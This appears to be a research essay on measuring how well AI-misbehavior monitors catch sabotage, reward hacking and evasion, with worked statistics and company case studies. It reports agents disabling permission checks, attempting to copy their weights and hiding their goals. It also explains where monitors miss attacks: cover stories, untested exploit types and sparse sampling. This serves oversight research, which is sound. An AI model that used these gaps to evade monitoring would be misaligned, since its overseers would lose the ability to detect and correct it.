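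No confidence interval accounts for mistakes in the code or the records. A bootstrap repeats the same calculation on resampled data, so such a mistake affects every replicate. Readers are more likely to find these mistakes if the evaluator publishes the score for each episode.

### Re-selecting the threshold in each replicate

To include the threshold's uncertainty, an evaluator can repeatedly resample the innocent and misbehavior episodes separately, each time choosing a new threshold from the resampled innocent episodes and recomputing the catch rate. The spread of the catch rates then reflects the sampling uncertainty in both sets of episodes.

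In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) did this 2,000 times for each of their main monitors. Part of their benchmark tests whether monitors detect when a user splits a harmful request into innocuous pieces. The simplest monitor reads one agent message at a time and scores it from 1 to 10. With false alarms limited to 10%, it caught 78% of 1,059 harmful transcripts. A Wilson interval calculated with a fixed threshold would run from 76% to 81%, but the paper's bootstrap interval extends down to 0%.

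In 12% of the replicates, no threshold met the false-alarm limit. Some innocent transcripts had received the highest score, so even the strictest threshold flagged them. The 12% figure suggests that about 45 of the 525 innocent transcripts had this score, close to the 52 that the limit allows. When a replicate included too many of them, the monitor had no usable threshold, and Pramod and colleagues recorded its catch rate as 0, as if it flagged nothing. Discarding these replicates would have hidden the problem, but readers need to know that the 0% comes from this convention.

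The same monitor had a usable threshold for detecting instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Its catch rate was 82%, with a bootstrap interval from 77% to 85%, about twice as wide as an interval computed with the threshold held fixed.

The bootstrap is still unreliable with small samples even when it re-selects the threshold. In one of Zhou and Qin's simulations, with 20 patients in each group and a true catch rate of 93%, a standard bootstrap interval contained the true rate only 71% of the time. Their preferred method adds about two catches and two misses to every replicate, then builds the interval from the mean and standard deviation of the results. That interval contained the true rate 93% of the time. On real data from 21 patients with melanoma and 51 without, the measured catch rate was 71%, but the standard bootstrap gave an interval from 100% to 100%. Zhou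 and Qin's method gave an interval from 29% to 93%. Even their method performed poorly when the true rate was 95% or higher and the samples were small.

A developer who has already chosen a threshold can avoid much of this difficulty by reporting the monitor's performance at that threshold. If nobody used the test episodes to choose it, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are binomial proportions, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to each. The paper on *pROC*, a software package for evaluating medical tests, warns against reporting only one of the two intervals. In its example, the interval for the catch rate is 26% to 54% at a fixed threshold and 33% to 69% at a fixed 10% false-alarm rate.

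If the false-alarm limit is strict, the evaluator can choose a threshold that meets it with 95% confidence. Gao shows that a 5% limit requires at least 59 independent innocent episodes, the same as the number of misbehavior examples needed to claim a 95% catch rate with no misses. With exactly 59 episodes, the monitor may flag only scores above the highest innocent score, while with 120 it may flag those above the second-highest. In the normal example, moving the threshold from the sixth-highest score to the second-highest would lower the catch rate from about 80% to about 64%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent innocent cases, so the procedure set no threshold.

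These guarantees apply only if later innocent episodes resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In another of Gao's tests, a threshold certified to keep false alarms below 10% flagged 14 of 75 innocent cases, or 19%. If the two sets of cases had come from the same population, a result this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar problem with detectors for jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, then tested them on prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of the innocent prompts, depending on the language model.

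### Choosing the monitor on the episodes that score it

When misbehavior episodes are scarce, developers are tempted to use the same ones both to tune or choose a monitor and to estimate its catch rate. They might try a probe at every layer of a model, rewrite a monitor's prompt several times, or compare combinations of monitors, then report the best result. Choosing the best three-monitor ensemble from ten candidates means comparing 120 combinations.

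Suppose a developer tests several monitors on 20 misbehavior episodes and picks the one that catches the most. Every monitor has a true catch rate of 80%, so the choice makes no real difference. If their results are independent, the binomial model gives:

| Monitors compared | Average measured rate of the best | Chance that its lower bound exceeds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 5 | 90% | 6% |
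| 20 | 95% | 21% |
| 100 | 98% | 69% |

With 20 test episodes, the best-scoring of 20 monitors has a measured catch rate that averages 95%, 15 points above its true rate. Its nominal 95% lower bound is above the true rate about one time in five. With 200 episodes, the measured catch rate would average about 85%.

Real candidates usually agree on many episodes, which reduces the bias. If all 20 monitors gave the same verdict on 15 of the episodes and were independent on the other five, the winner would score 85% on average. A developer who kept count of the candidates can correct for the selection by dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates. After comparing 20 monitors, a perfect score on 20 episodes then supports a catch rate of at least 74%, instead of 86% without the correction. The correction holds however similar the monitors are, but it fails if the developer leaves abandoned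 versions out of the count.

In cross-validation, an evaluator repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Although each test uses held-out data, the lowest error among many settings is still too optimistic. Varma and Simon (2006) demonstrated this in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, using random data in which the two classes did not differ. They chose each classifier's settings to minimize its cross-validation error, then measured the true error on independent data. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* warns that the bias can be substantial with fewer than a few hundred examples and many settings. A noisy comparison can also lead the developer to choose a worse monitor, a risk that Cawley and Talbot (2010) call over-fitting in model selection in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection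 and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*.

The choice of layer can matter a great deal for probes. In one evaluation in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a probe's AUC (the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) was 0.65 at layer 4 and 0.86 at layer 22. The usual validation procedure had picked layer 4, so the researchers used a different procedure for that probe and published both results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all 32 layers on training data alone, so the choice could not bias the results on its evaluation sets.

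Tuning does not always inflate results noticeably. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared ten settings for a probe of whether a model's answer was correct, and found that tuning changed the estimated AUC by only 0.005 for one model. For another model, the estimate was slightly lower without the extra safeguards against inflation than with them. The procedure consistently picked similar settings, so a lucky choice was unlikely to raise the estimate much.

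Patching a monitor and retesting it on the same misses is a more direct form of reuse. Suppose a monitor catches 14 of 20 episodes. The developer reads the six misses, adds a warning about each to the monitor's prompt, and the new version catches all 20. Treating this as a fresh test would give a lower bound of 86%. But the patched monitor might have improved only on those six episodes, in which case its catch rate on new ones would still be about 70%. For example, a line about clocks in the prompt would probably fix METR's missed case of the altered clock without helping the monitor notice other ways of falsifying a measurement. The old episodes can still show whether a patch has broken anything, but measuring the new catch rate requires new episodes.

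### What separate test episodes cost

The simplest protection is to divide the episodes, tune the monitor on one part and score it once on the other. This makes the estimate less precise because fewer episodes are left for testing. Suppose a red team has 40 independent strategies and the monitor catches every strategy it is tested on. Testing on all 40 supports a catch rate of at least 93%. Keeping 20 for tuning lowers that bound to 86%, and keeping 30 lowers it to 74%.

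The developer has to hold out whole strategies, because a random split puts near-copies of the same episode on both sides. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests detectors in both ways. In one design, every type of attack appears in both training and test data. In the other, each test covers a family of attacks that is absent from training, and the researchers also hold out innocent sessions from the same machines. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), the accuracy of the probes had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across tests when the researchers split examples at random, but between 0.25 and 0.30 when they held out one of 29 datasets at a time. A probe's result on one unfamiliar dataset was therefore a poor guide to its result on the next.

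Nested cross-validation lets a developer use every episode for both tuning and testing. With five groups of strategies, the developer sets one group aside, runs the whole tuning process on the other four, and tests the chosen monitor on the fifth. After repeating this for each group, the developer has scored every episode with a monitor tuned without it. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that nested cross-validation gave unbiased estimates at every sample size, while ordinary cross-validation remained too optimistic even with 1,000 examples. Choosing the input features outside the nested procedure caused much more bias than choosing other settings outside it. This suggests that a developer tuning a probe would do better to choose its layer within the nested procedure.

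Nested cross-validation needs no extra episodes, but it evaluates five slightly different monitors, each tuned on less data than the final one. The monitors also share some of their training data, so a binomial bound on the pooled catches is only approximate. The method suits probes, which a computer can retrain in minutes. It works poorly for prompts that a person writes after reading transcripts, because the person can't forget one group of misses before tuning on the next.

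Developers can also pre-register a test by committing to the monitor, the threshold and the analysis before they collect the episodes. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) built probes that detect when an agent is about to leak a secret under pressure from another agent. For one of the two models, Raghav committed the analysis plan, threshold and success criterion to the code repository before the test episodes existed. For the other, Qwen3-32B, Raghav fixed the probe using 66 leaks and tested it on 38 new ones, where it caught 82%, with a Wilson interval from 67% to 91%. If all 104 leaks had been available for testing, the same catch rate would have given an interval from about 74% to 88%. The threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of innocent model calls. Because an episode contains many calls, stopping the agent at every alarm would have halted most innocent episodes.

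Pre-registration also limits what evaluators can do when a test yields too few cases. Gao had required at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt but obtained 38, and reported the shortfall instead of adding two more cases after seeing the results. If a developer improves the monitor after a pre-registered test, a claim about the improved monitor needs another set of unseen episodes.

### Why a high AUC does not settle the catch rate

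An ROC curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, and AUC is the area under it. Because AUC compares every misbehavior episode with every innocent one, it often has a much narrower confidence interval than the catch rate at one strict threshold. But most of the area comes from false-alarm rates too high for any developer to accept.

If the catch rate is p at a false-alarm rate of α, the AUC can be as high as

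1 − α(1 − p)

A monitor that catches nothing at a 5% false-alarm rate can have an AUC of up to 0.95. The AUC reaches 0.95 when every misbehavior episode ranks above 95% of the innocent ones and below the remaining 5%.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors on attack types absent from their training data. For one type, a detector had an AUC of 0.949 but caught only 10% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Most of these attacks scored higher than most normal traffic but lower than the highest-scoring 1% of it.

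A monitor with a higher AUC can also catch less misbehavior at a given false-alarm limit. In Pramod and colleagues' tests on split-up harmful requests, the simplest monitor had an AUC of 0.88 when it ran on Mistral Small 3.2 and 0.86 when it ran on a small Qwen model. With false alarms limited to 10%, it caught 35% of harmful transcripts on Mistral and 69% on Qwen. Gao found that changing a probe's training objective to focus on low false-alarm rates reduced its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918, but raised its catch rate from 78% to 81% and lowered its false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar change aimed at a 5% limit made the catch rate worse.

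### Extending a fitted ROC curve

An evaluator with too few innocent episodes to measure a 1% false-alarm rate could fit a smooth ROC curve to the part with enough data and extend it. The binormal model is a common choice. It assumes that some transformation of the scores would make both groups follow normal curves. If it holds, the ROC curve becomes a straight line once the evaluator converts both rates to positions on a standard normal curve:

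Φ⁻¹(catch rate) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) fits this line to results from mammography. The fit can smooth out noise within the range of the data, but estimates beyond that range depend on the assumed shape.

In a rough test on the intrusion detector, a binormal curve with equal spread in both groups and an AUC of 0.949 gives a catch rate of 49% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the researchers measured 10%. This curve uses only the AUC, so a fit to more of the data might do better.

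A line that fits catch rates well at some false-alarm rates can still be wrong at others, as this hypothetical example shows. A monitor's scores for misbehavior follow a normal curve with a mean of 2.5. Its scores for 98% of innocent episodes follow one with a mean of 0. The other 2% look very suspicious, perhaps because a user legitimately asked the agent to edit its own tests, and their scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 4. All three curves have a standard deviation of 1. The line below passes through the true catch rates at false-alarm rates of 10% and 20%, with no sampling error.

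| False-alarm rate | Catch rate from the fitted line | True catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 94% |
| 10% | 87% | 87% |
| 5% | 76% | 74% |
| 1% | 47% | 7% |

An evaluator who checked the line at 5% would find it nearly correct. At 1%, almost all the false alarms come from the unusual innocent episodes, which have little effect on the rest of the curve. More misbehavior episodes would not reveal the error, because it comes from the innocent scores.

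A wrong model can also make the estimated catch rate too low. In simulations with 300 cases in each group, *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) found that one misspecified model did this at low false-alarm rates, while another erred mainly at high ones. The *pROC* paper shows that results on real data also depend on the model. Fitting normal distributions lowered the AUC by 5 percentage points, and binormal smoothing raised it by 2. The paper recommends fitting distributions only when their shape is clearly known.

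Gao sets no threshold when the innocent sample is too small, rather than extrapolating. This seems safer for monitors because a few strange but innocent episodes can determine the catch rate at a strict false-alarm limit. Certifying a 1% limit requires at least 299 independent innocent episodes, but most developers can collect those far more easily than another 30 examples of sabotage.

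## Whether the test examples resemble the misbehavior that matters

A confidence interval describes only the population from which the evaluator drew the test episodes. If a monitor catches 59 of 59 independent scripted sabotage attempts, the lower bound of 95% on its catch rate applies to further attempts of the scripted kinds, not to sabotage that an agent devises for itself.

### Four sources of examples

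| Source | What the episodes represent | How they enter the test |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Misbehavior during ordinary work or ordinary tests | A person or a monitor noticed them |
| Elicited | What an agent chooses to do in an environment that tempts it | The evaluator designs the temptation and keeps the runs where the agent gives in |
| Prompted or rewritten | What an agent does when told to misbehave, often with the instruction edited out afterwards | The evaluator picks the harmful act and keeps the runs that complete it |
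| Scripted | A fixed sequence of actions | The evaluator writes down exploits they have thought of |

Natural episodes of misbehavior are closest to what a monitor faces in use, but the known ones are not a random sample. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent that started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, probably by mistake. Anthropic's offline monitoring did not cover these agents, and staff found out because the jobs had disappeared, so they might never have learned of an agent that had only copied a file.

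Elicited episodes show what an agent chooses to do, but only in a setting the evaluator designed. In Kezendirane's sandbox, for example, nobody told the agent to cheat, but its tools made cheating easy. Severe misbehavior can be rare even under temptation. Researchers at AISI cite one scenario in which a model tried to copy its own weights in about 1% of runs, so an evaluator would need about 100 runs to get each example. An agent that recognizes the scenario as a test may also behave differently during real work.

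Prompting an agent to misbehave produces examples on demand, but the agent is then following an instruction. METR found that prompted agents tend to reveal the instruction in their reasoning. Editing out these remarks leaves a transcript that no model produced in that form.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) measures how much telling a model to hide something helps a monitor that reads its reasoning. Duzan and Stickland added an irrelevant detail to a task, such as a remark that one airline had faced criticism over its labor practices, and kept the cases where it changed the model's answer. The user mentioned the detail in passing in one version, and in the other told the model to act on it and hide that it had. The monitor knew which detail to look for.

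When models were given the explicit instruction, the monitor detected between 60% and 94% of the changed answers, because the models repeated the instruction in their reasoning. With the passing remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third and about the same in the fourth. In one task, adding a system prompt that a developer might use to reduce bias cut detection of the remark's influence from 16% to 5%, although the remark still swayed the answers. The models made biased choices rather than committing sabotage, so the gap may differ for agents that do real damage. Still, a test that uses only episodes with explicit instructions could greatly overstate a monitor's catch rate.

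Removing remarks that reveal the hidden goal does not always lower a monitor's catch rate. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its monitors flagged 96% of a set of stealthy sabotage transcripts, and 97% when the reasoning no longer discussed the hidden goal directly.

Scripted episodes have the most certain labels, because their author decided every action. They are useful for checking whether a monitor recognizes a known exploit. But the author can script only exploits that somebody has thought of, and the monitor's developer has often thought of the same ones.

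### Verification bias

Verification bias occurs when a test's result affects which cases receive a reliable diagnosis. A patient with an abnormal exercise test is more likely to have the invasive scan that confirms heart disease. The confirmed cases therefore include too few that the exercise test missed, so the test looks more sensitive than it is. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this in 1983.

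A monitor has the same problem when people learn about misbehavior mainly from its flags. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 episodes contain misbehavior. The monitor catches 60 of them and also flags 140 innocent episodes. Reviewers read all 200 flagged episodes and a random 2% of the other 9,800. They find all 60 catches but, on average, fewer than one of the 40 misses. If they find one, the catch rate among known examples is 60/61, or 98%, with a lower bound of 92%, even though the true rate is 60%.

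More generally, let p be the true catch rate. If people learn of a share d of the episodes that the monitor catches and a share u of those it misses, the expected catch rate among known episodes is about

pd / (pd + (1 − p)u)

Collecting more examples in the same way does not remove the bias, because d and u stay the same.

Begg and Greenes's correction weights each confirmed case by the number of cases it represents. The one known miss came from a 2% sample, so it counts as 50 misses, and the corrected catch rate is 60/110, or 55%. This is close to the true rate, but it depends on a single episode. The corrected rate would be 100% if the reviewers had found no misses, which would happen 45% of the time, and 38% if they had found two.

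Known examples can also make a search of old transcripts look more reliable than it is. When Anthropic scanned its records for cases where models had reached the open internet, it found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar severity. Finding four out of four supports only a catch rate of at least 47%, even if the incidents are independent. They may not be, because the same partner had built the cybersecurity tests that produced all four. The scan and whatever review found the original four could also both have missed incidents that leave little trace in a transcript.

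### Spectrum bias

Ransohoff and Feinstein described spectrum bias in 1978. The spectrum is the range of severity among the patients in a study. A medical test can look very sensitive in patients with advanced disease but miss many of the early cases that doctors most want to find. For a monitor, blatant misbehavior is the equivalent of advanced disease.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1,000 episodes and employees notice some of them without any help from the monitor:

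| Kind of misbehavior | Episodes | Monitor's catch rate | Episodes employees notice | Noticed episodes that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 300 | 98% | 150 | 147 |
| Subtle | 700 | 40% | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 57% | 164 | 153 |

The measured catch rate is 153/164, or 93%, with a lower bound of 89%, but the true rate is 57%. The error comes entirely from the mix of blatant and subtle episodes in the sample, because employees notice half of the blatant ones but only 2% of the subtle ones. There is no verification bias, since employees are no more likely to notice an episode of a given kind if the monitor catches it.

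*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* measured a similar effect in monitors that screen users' requests. It tested 647 harmful requests in three versions each, with the same aim but increasingly blunt wording. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary requests, the monitor Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions but only 15% of the indirect ones. The model it was protecting answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. A test on blunt requests would therefore mostly measure how well the monitor catches requests the model would refuse anyway. The effect was smaller for another monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, which flagged 76% of the blunt versions and 59% of the indirect ones.

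### AISI's 2025 classifier test

In 2025, AISI researchers tested a single monitor on many kinds of example. The monitor used Claude Sonnet 4, now well behind the frontier, with a barely tuned prompt. It rated each transcript from 1 to 100 for how likely the transcript was to show intentional misbehavior. The researchers presented the results as a demonstration of how to run such a test.

The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 3 of about 3,000 transcripts (0.1%) they had assembled to stand in for ordinary use. About 2,000 of these were chatbot conversations, 471 were honest agent runs, and 526 came from METR's dataset, including 26 natural reward hacks.

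At this threshold, the catch rate ranged from 0% to 85% depending on the type of example, and was 7% for METR's natural reward hacks. The monitor also did badly on several kinds of prompted sabotage when the agent invented a cover story or avoided discussing its goal. These included sabotage of the code that runs an AI company's infrastructure, where a miss could be harmful.

The threshold partly explains the 7%. The researchers limited all flags, rather than just false alarms, to 0.1% of the transcripts used to set the threshold, which allowed three flags. Those transcripts included 26 reward hacks, nearly 1% of the total, so even with a perfect ranking the monitor could catch at most 3 of the 26, or 12%. Two of its three flags were reward hacks.

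A threshold set from three flags is also very imprecise. Even with no tied scores, the share of ordinary transcripts above the third-highest of 3,000 scores could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.24%. The monitor gave only whole-number scores, and moving the threshold by one point could change the flag rate considerably.

The 7% is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor built in late 2026 would catch reward hacks. The differences in catch rate between types of misbehavior are more informative, because the same monitor used the same threshold throughout. The researchers could have reported almost any catch rate up to 85%, depending on which examples they emphasized.

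### An exploit that no prompt named

Kezendirane held back the third exploit, in which the agent completes extra orders nobody asked for, to test how a monitor handles an unfamiliar exploit. Neither the monitors' prompts nor the two-rule program mentioned it.

Gemini caught all 10 scripted episodes of the known exploits but at first flagged 0 of 5 episodes of this one. That result alone was compatible with a catch rate as high as 45%, so Kezendirane pre-registered a larger test of 25 episodes. Gemini again flagged none, whichever prompt or form of evidence was used.

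Gemini usually detected what the agent did, and 82 of its 100 explanations in the replication mentioned the extra work on orders outside the task. One prompt told it to count only the two known exploits as manipulation, so it was following instructions when it did not count the third. But it also did not count the third exploit under the prompt that defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. A lower threshold would probably not have helped much, since every score on the original five episodes was 0.10 or below.

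Combining Gemini with the two-rule program would not have revealed the problem either. The program caught all 14 of the agent's own attempts at the known exploits, but it also flagged none of the scripted episodes of the unnamed exploit.

The result shows that a monitor with an excellent record on known exploits can fail completely on another, but one script is too few to estimate how often this happens. To do that, an evaluator would need many different exploits that the monitor's developer had never seen.

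### How the mix changes the catch rate

Agents also attempted the unnamed exploit. In Kezendirane's first agent study, the agent tried a known exploit in 14 episodes and tried only the unnamed one in 2 others. In a later study with a different agent and a modified task, the counts were 4 and 9. If the combined monitor caught every known exploit and missed every attempt at the unnamed one, as it did with the scripts, its catch rate would be 14/16 (88%) on the first agent's attempts and 4/13 (31%) on the second's. Most attempts at the unnamed exploit did not raise the score, so the gap would be smaller if only successful exploits counted.

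An evaluator who knows the catch rate for each type can recompute the total for any mix. If w_j is the share of future misbehavior that belongs to type j, and p_j is the monitor's catch rate on that type, the overall catch rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_k p_k

If the test includes n_j independent episodes of type j, the variance of the estimate is the sum over all types of

w_j² × p_j(1 − p_j)/n_j

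Here is a hypothetical test of 40 episodes:

| Type | Caught | Lower bound | Share of test | Expected share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tests | 19 of 20 | 78% | 50% | 20% |
| Falsified data | 7 of 10 | 39% | 25% | 30% |
| Disabled logging | 4 of 10 | 15% | 25% | 50% |

The pooled catch rate is 30/40, or 75%. Reweighting to the expected mix lowers it to 60%. The standard error rises from 5.8 to 8.9 percentage points because half the weight is now on only ten episodes.

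The variance formula assumes the weights are known, but they are usually guesses. Known cases of misbehavior are a poor basis for estimating them because those cases are subject to both verification bias and spectrum bias. An evaluator can at least publish the counts for each type of misbehavior so that readers can apply their own weights.

Reweighting cannot correct for a type of misbehavior that is missing from the test. If a share *u* of future misbehavior belongs to untested types, the evaluator can guarantee an overall catch rate of only (1 − *u*) times the rate on tested types, and the test gives no information about *u*. For example, if a fifth of misbehavior were of untested types, a 90% catch rate on tested types would guarantee only 72% overall.

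### The case for reporting the worst type

The overall catch rate can't be lower than the catch rate on the worst type, so a lower bound for the worst type holds for every mix of the tested types. This bound is also the relevant figure if an agent learns which type the monitor misses and switches to it. In the example, the smallest of the three lower bounds is 15%. An evaluator can report this as a 95% lower bound for the worst type without correcting for having compared three types. Whichever type is worst, its own bound exceeds its true catch rate at most 5% of the time, and the smallest of the three bounds can't be higher than that type's bound.

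The main objection to such a bound is that it can be very pessimistic. If the monitor catches all 30 episodes in a test, the pooled lower bound is 90%, but splitting the episodes into three types of ten lowers the bound for each type to 74%. The lowest measured rate is also too low on average. If a monitor's true catch rate is 80% for each of three types, the lowest of three ten-episode results will average about 69%. An evaluator can therefore make a monitor look worse by dividing the same episodes into more types, so it is best to define the types before the test.

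Anthropic's April results show how much the worst case can differ from the rest. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat its monitoring. One monitor resisted about three-quarters of ten medium-effort human strategies but caught almost none of the attacks that used the best one. Anthropic acknowledges that some strategies would make the catch rate very low if a model knew about them. It argues that its models are unlikely to exploit known gaps in its monitoring competently without being told the details. On this view, an average over likely behavior matters more than the worst case. The argument depends on what the model knows, so Anthropic would have to recheck it for each more capable model.

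### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A catch rate also depends on the labels being right. Suppose a share *m* of the episodes labelled as misbehavior are actually innocent. If the monitor catches a share *p* of real misbehavior and flags a share *f* of episodes like the mislabelled ones, the measured catch rate is

(1 − m)p + mf

If 10% of the episodes labelled as misbehavior are actually benign, a monitor with a true catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% has a measured catch rate of 81%, because benign episodes that it correctly passed are counted as misses. Automatic labelling can cause this error. Kezendirane notes that the hidden tests in EvilGenie, a reward-hacking benchmark, labelled some legitimate but incorrect solutions as hacks.

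Labelling errors can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a monitor catches 35 of 50 real misbehavior episodes, and the language model that labels the episodes tends to miss similar kinds of misbehavior. If it labels ten of the monitor's 15 misses as innocent, the measured catch rate rises from 70% to 35/40, or 88%. Labelling errors that were independent of the monitor's errors would not have this effect, because on average they would remove the same proportion of catches and misses.

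Episodes wrongly labelled innocent also distort the threshold. An estimated 6% of METR's unread runs are mislabelled. Suppose these are all misbehavior, and an evaluator uses the unread runs to set a threshold for 5% false alarms. Even a monitor that ranked every mislabelled run above every innocent one would then miss a sixth of the mislabelled runs, and all its apparent false alarms would be correct detections.

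Many episodes have no clear label. When the AISI researchers loosened their threshold to flag 1% of transcripts and reviewed 25 flagged ones, they judged six to be real misbehavior, five to be false alarms and 14 to be ambiguous. The share of correct flags could be from 24% to 80%, depending on how many of the ambiguous cases count as misbehavior. Ambiguous episodes can also change a catch rate. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 clear episodes of misbehavior but only 4 of 10 ambiguous ones, its catch rate is 90% without the ambiguous episodes and 73% with them.

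Leaving out ambiguous episodes creates spectrum bias. The AISI researchers give the example of an agent that writes in its reasoning that it has a chance to escape, then passes unchecked input to a database. The remark makes the agent's intent obvious. If a red team removes it to get past the monitor, a reader can no longer distinguish sabotage from an ordinary bug. If ten experts had to agree on every label, the labels would be very reliable, but most of the labeled episodes would be easy to catch.

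An evaluator can avoid some of this ambiguity by labelling what the agent did rather than what it intended. A sandbox can record whether the agent copied the model's weights or switched off a log. Kezendirane's replay method works this way and gives consistent labels, but it cannot distinguish deliberate cheating from confusion. This matters less for a monitor meant to prevent a particular kind of damage than for one meant to detect signs of bad intent.

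### The dispute over company evidence

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior, a problem called spectrum bias. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of employee reports, which GovAI does not give. Ten reports would support a catch rate of at least 74% on misbehavior that employees notice, and 59 would support at least 95%.

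OpenAI has some reasons for confidence. It monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, checks each run with several monitors, and has found misbehavior that employees did not report. One of its researchers argues that current models plan openly in their written reasoning, so a monitor would probably detect an agent considering how to evade it. This argument is weaker for misbehavior that an agent does not plan in writing, such as much of the cheating that AISI found. The researcher also described red-teaming the monitor as a high priority.

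Anthropic instead tests its monitors mainly on synthetic attacks, for which it publishes some sample sizes. The lower bounds below follow from its counts and treat transcripts as independent:

| Date and type of transcript | Flagged | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, synthetic attacks on representative scenarios | 91% of 187 | 87% |
| February 2026, simple red-team runs from AISI | 37 of 37 | 92% |
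| February 2026, other red-team runs | 98% of 46 | 90% |
| February 2026, real transcripts edited by hand | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| April 2026, internal red-team transcripts | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| April 2026, internal transcripts with reckless or risky actions | 5 of 7 | 34% |

The February figures, from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), are for a monitor that used Claude Opus 4.5, and the April figures are for a later monitor that reasons before giving its verdict. The largest samples are synthetic, and the samples of the most natural examples are among the smallest. Adding reasoning raised the April monitor's flag rate on synthetic transcripts from 92% to 100%, but reduced the number of real transcripts it flagged from six of seven to five. A difference of one transcript is no evidence that the monitor got worse on real incidents, but the synthetic result does not show that it improved on them.

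GovAI's main objection concerns what happens after a flag. In February, Anthropic's monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week. Another model filtered out common false positives, a tool summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had tested the monitor but not the filter. If the monitor flags 91% of attacks, the filter keeps 80% of those, and the researcher recognizes 90% of what remains, the process catches 66%. The 80% and 90% are hypothetical, since Anthropic had not published the real figures.

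Anthropic can reply that it has few alternatives to synthetic attacks, because neither its monitors nor its employees had found any real actions that would contribute significantly to the sabotage scenarios it worries about. It also disclosed the untested filter, the small samples and the attack strategy that worked. GovAI recommends making synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones and reporting how many reach human review, how many the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes.

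GovAI also wants companies to report how much of their agents' output they monitor. Anthropic samples 25% of the consequential tool calls from its common coding agents, but 0.2% of most other internal tool-use traffic. If the monitor samples actions independently, it will read at least one action in 94% of ten-action episodes at the higher rate and in 2% at the lower one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%.

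Critics cite real incidents that went unnoticed. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office points out that an April 2026 incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, asks why the company is confident that it would notice severe misalignment when it had overlooked unintended internet access in more than 141,000 test runs. The monitor may never have been run on these transcripts, so the failures do not show that it misjudged them. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

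Better coverage would not answer GovAI's question about the later stages. Anthropic could start by running the 12 transcripts in the last two rows of the table through the filter and the summarizing tool, then reporting how many reach a reviewer.

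## Estimating missed episodes from deployment logs

Reviewers can learn a monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, by reading the transcripts it flags. The catch rate also depends on the misbehavior the monitor misses. If *F* flagged transcripts and *U* unflagged ones contain misbehavior, the catch rate is *F*/(*F* + *U*), and reading more flagged transcripts does not help estimate *U*.

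In Transluce's study of real coding sessions, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a careful check of the severe cases covered only precision. The researchers asked a second model to argue against every case their main judge had rated severe. The second model could overturn findings but not add any. Apart from a comparison with a small hand-labelled set, little in the procedure would have revealed severe cases the judge had missed, so the reported rates of about 2% may be too low.

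### A million transcripts

Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts and flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm misbehavior in 60 of those, a precision of 6%. The reviewers then read 3,000 transcripts drawn at random from the 999,000 unflagged ones and find no misbehavior.

By the zero-miss bound, up to 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%, of the unflagged transcripts could still contain misbehavior. That is about 997 transcripts, so the catch rate could be as low as 60/1,057, or 6%. (It matches the precision only by coincidence.)

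The simple estimate, by contrast, is 100%, because the reviewers found no misses. If they had found one, it would have represented 333 transcripts and the estimate would have dropped to 15%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that such estimates give people who evaluate their own work a perverse incentive to read fewer documents, since a smaller sample is less likely to include a miss.

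A review is also quite likely to find no missed episodes when the monitor is poor. If the monitor had missed 40 episodes, for a true catch rate of 60%, a random sample of 3,000 would include none of them 89% of the time. If it had missed 540, for a catch rate of 10%, the sample would still include none of them 20% of the time.

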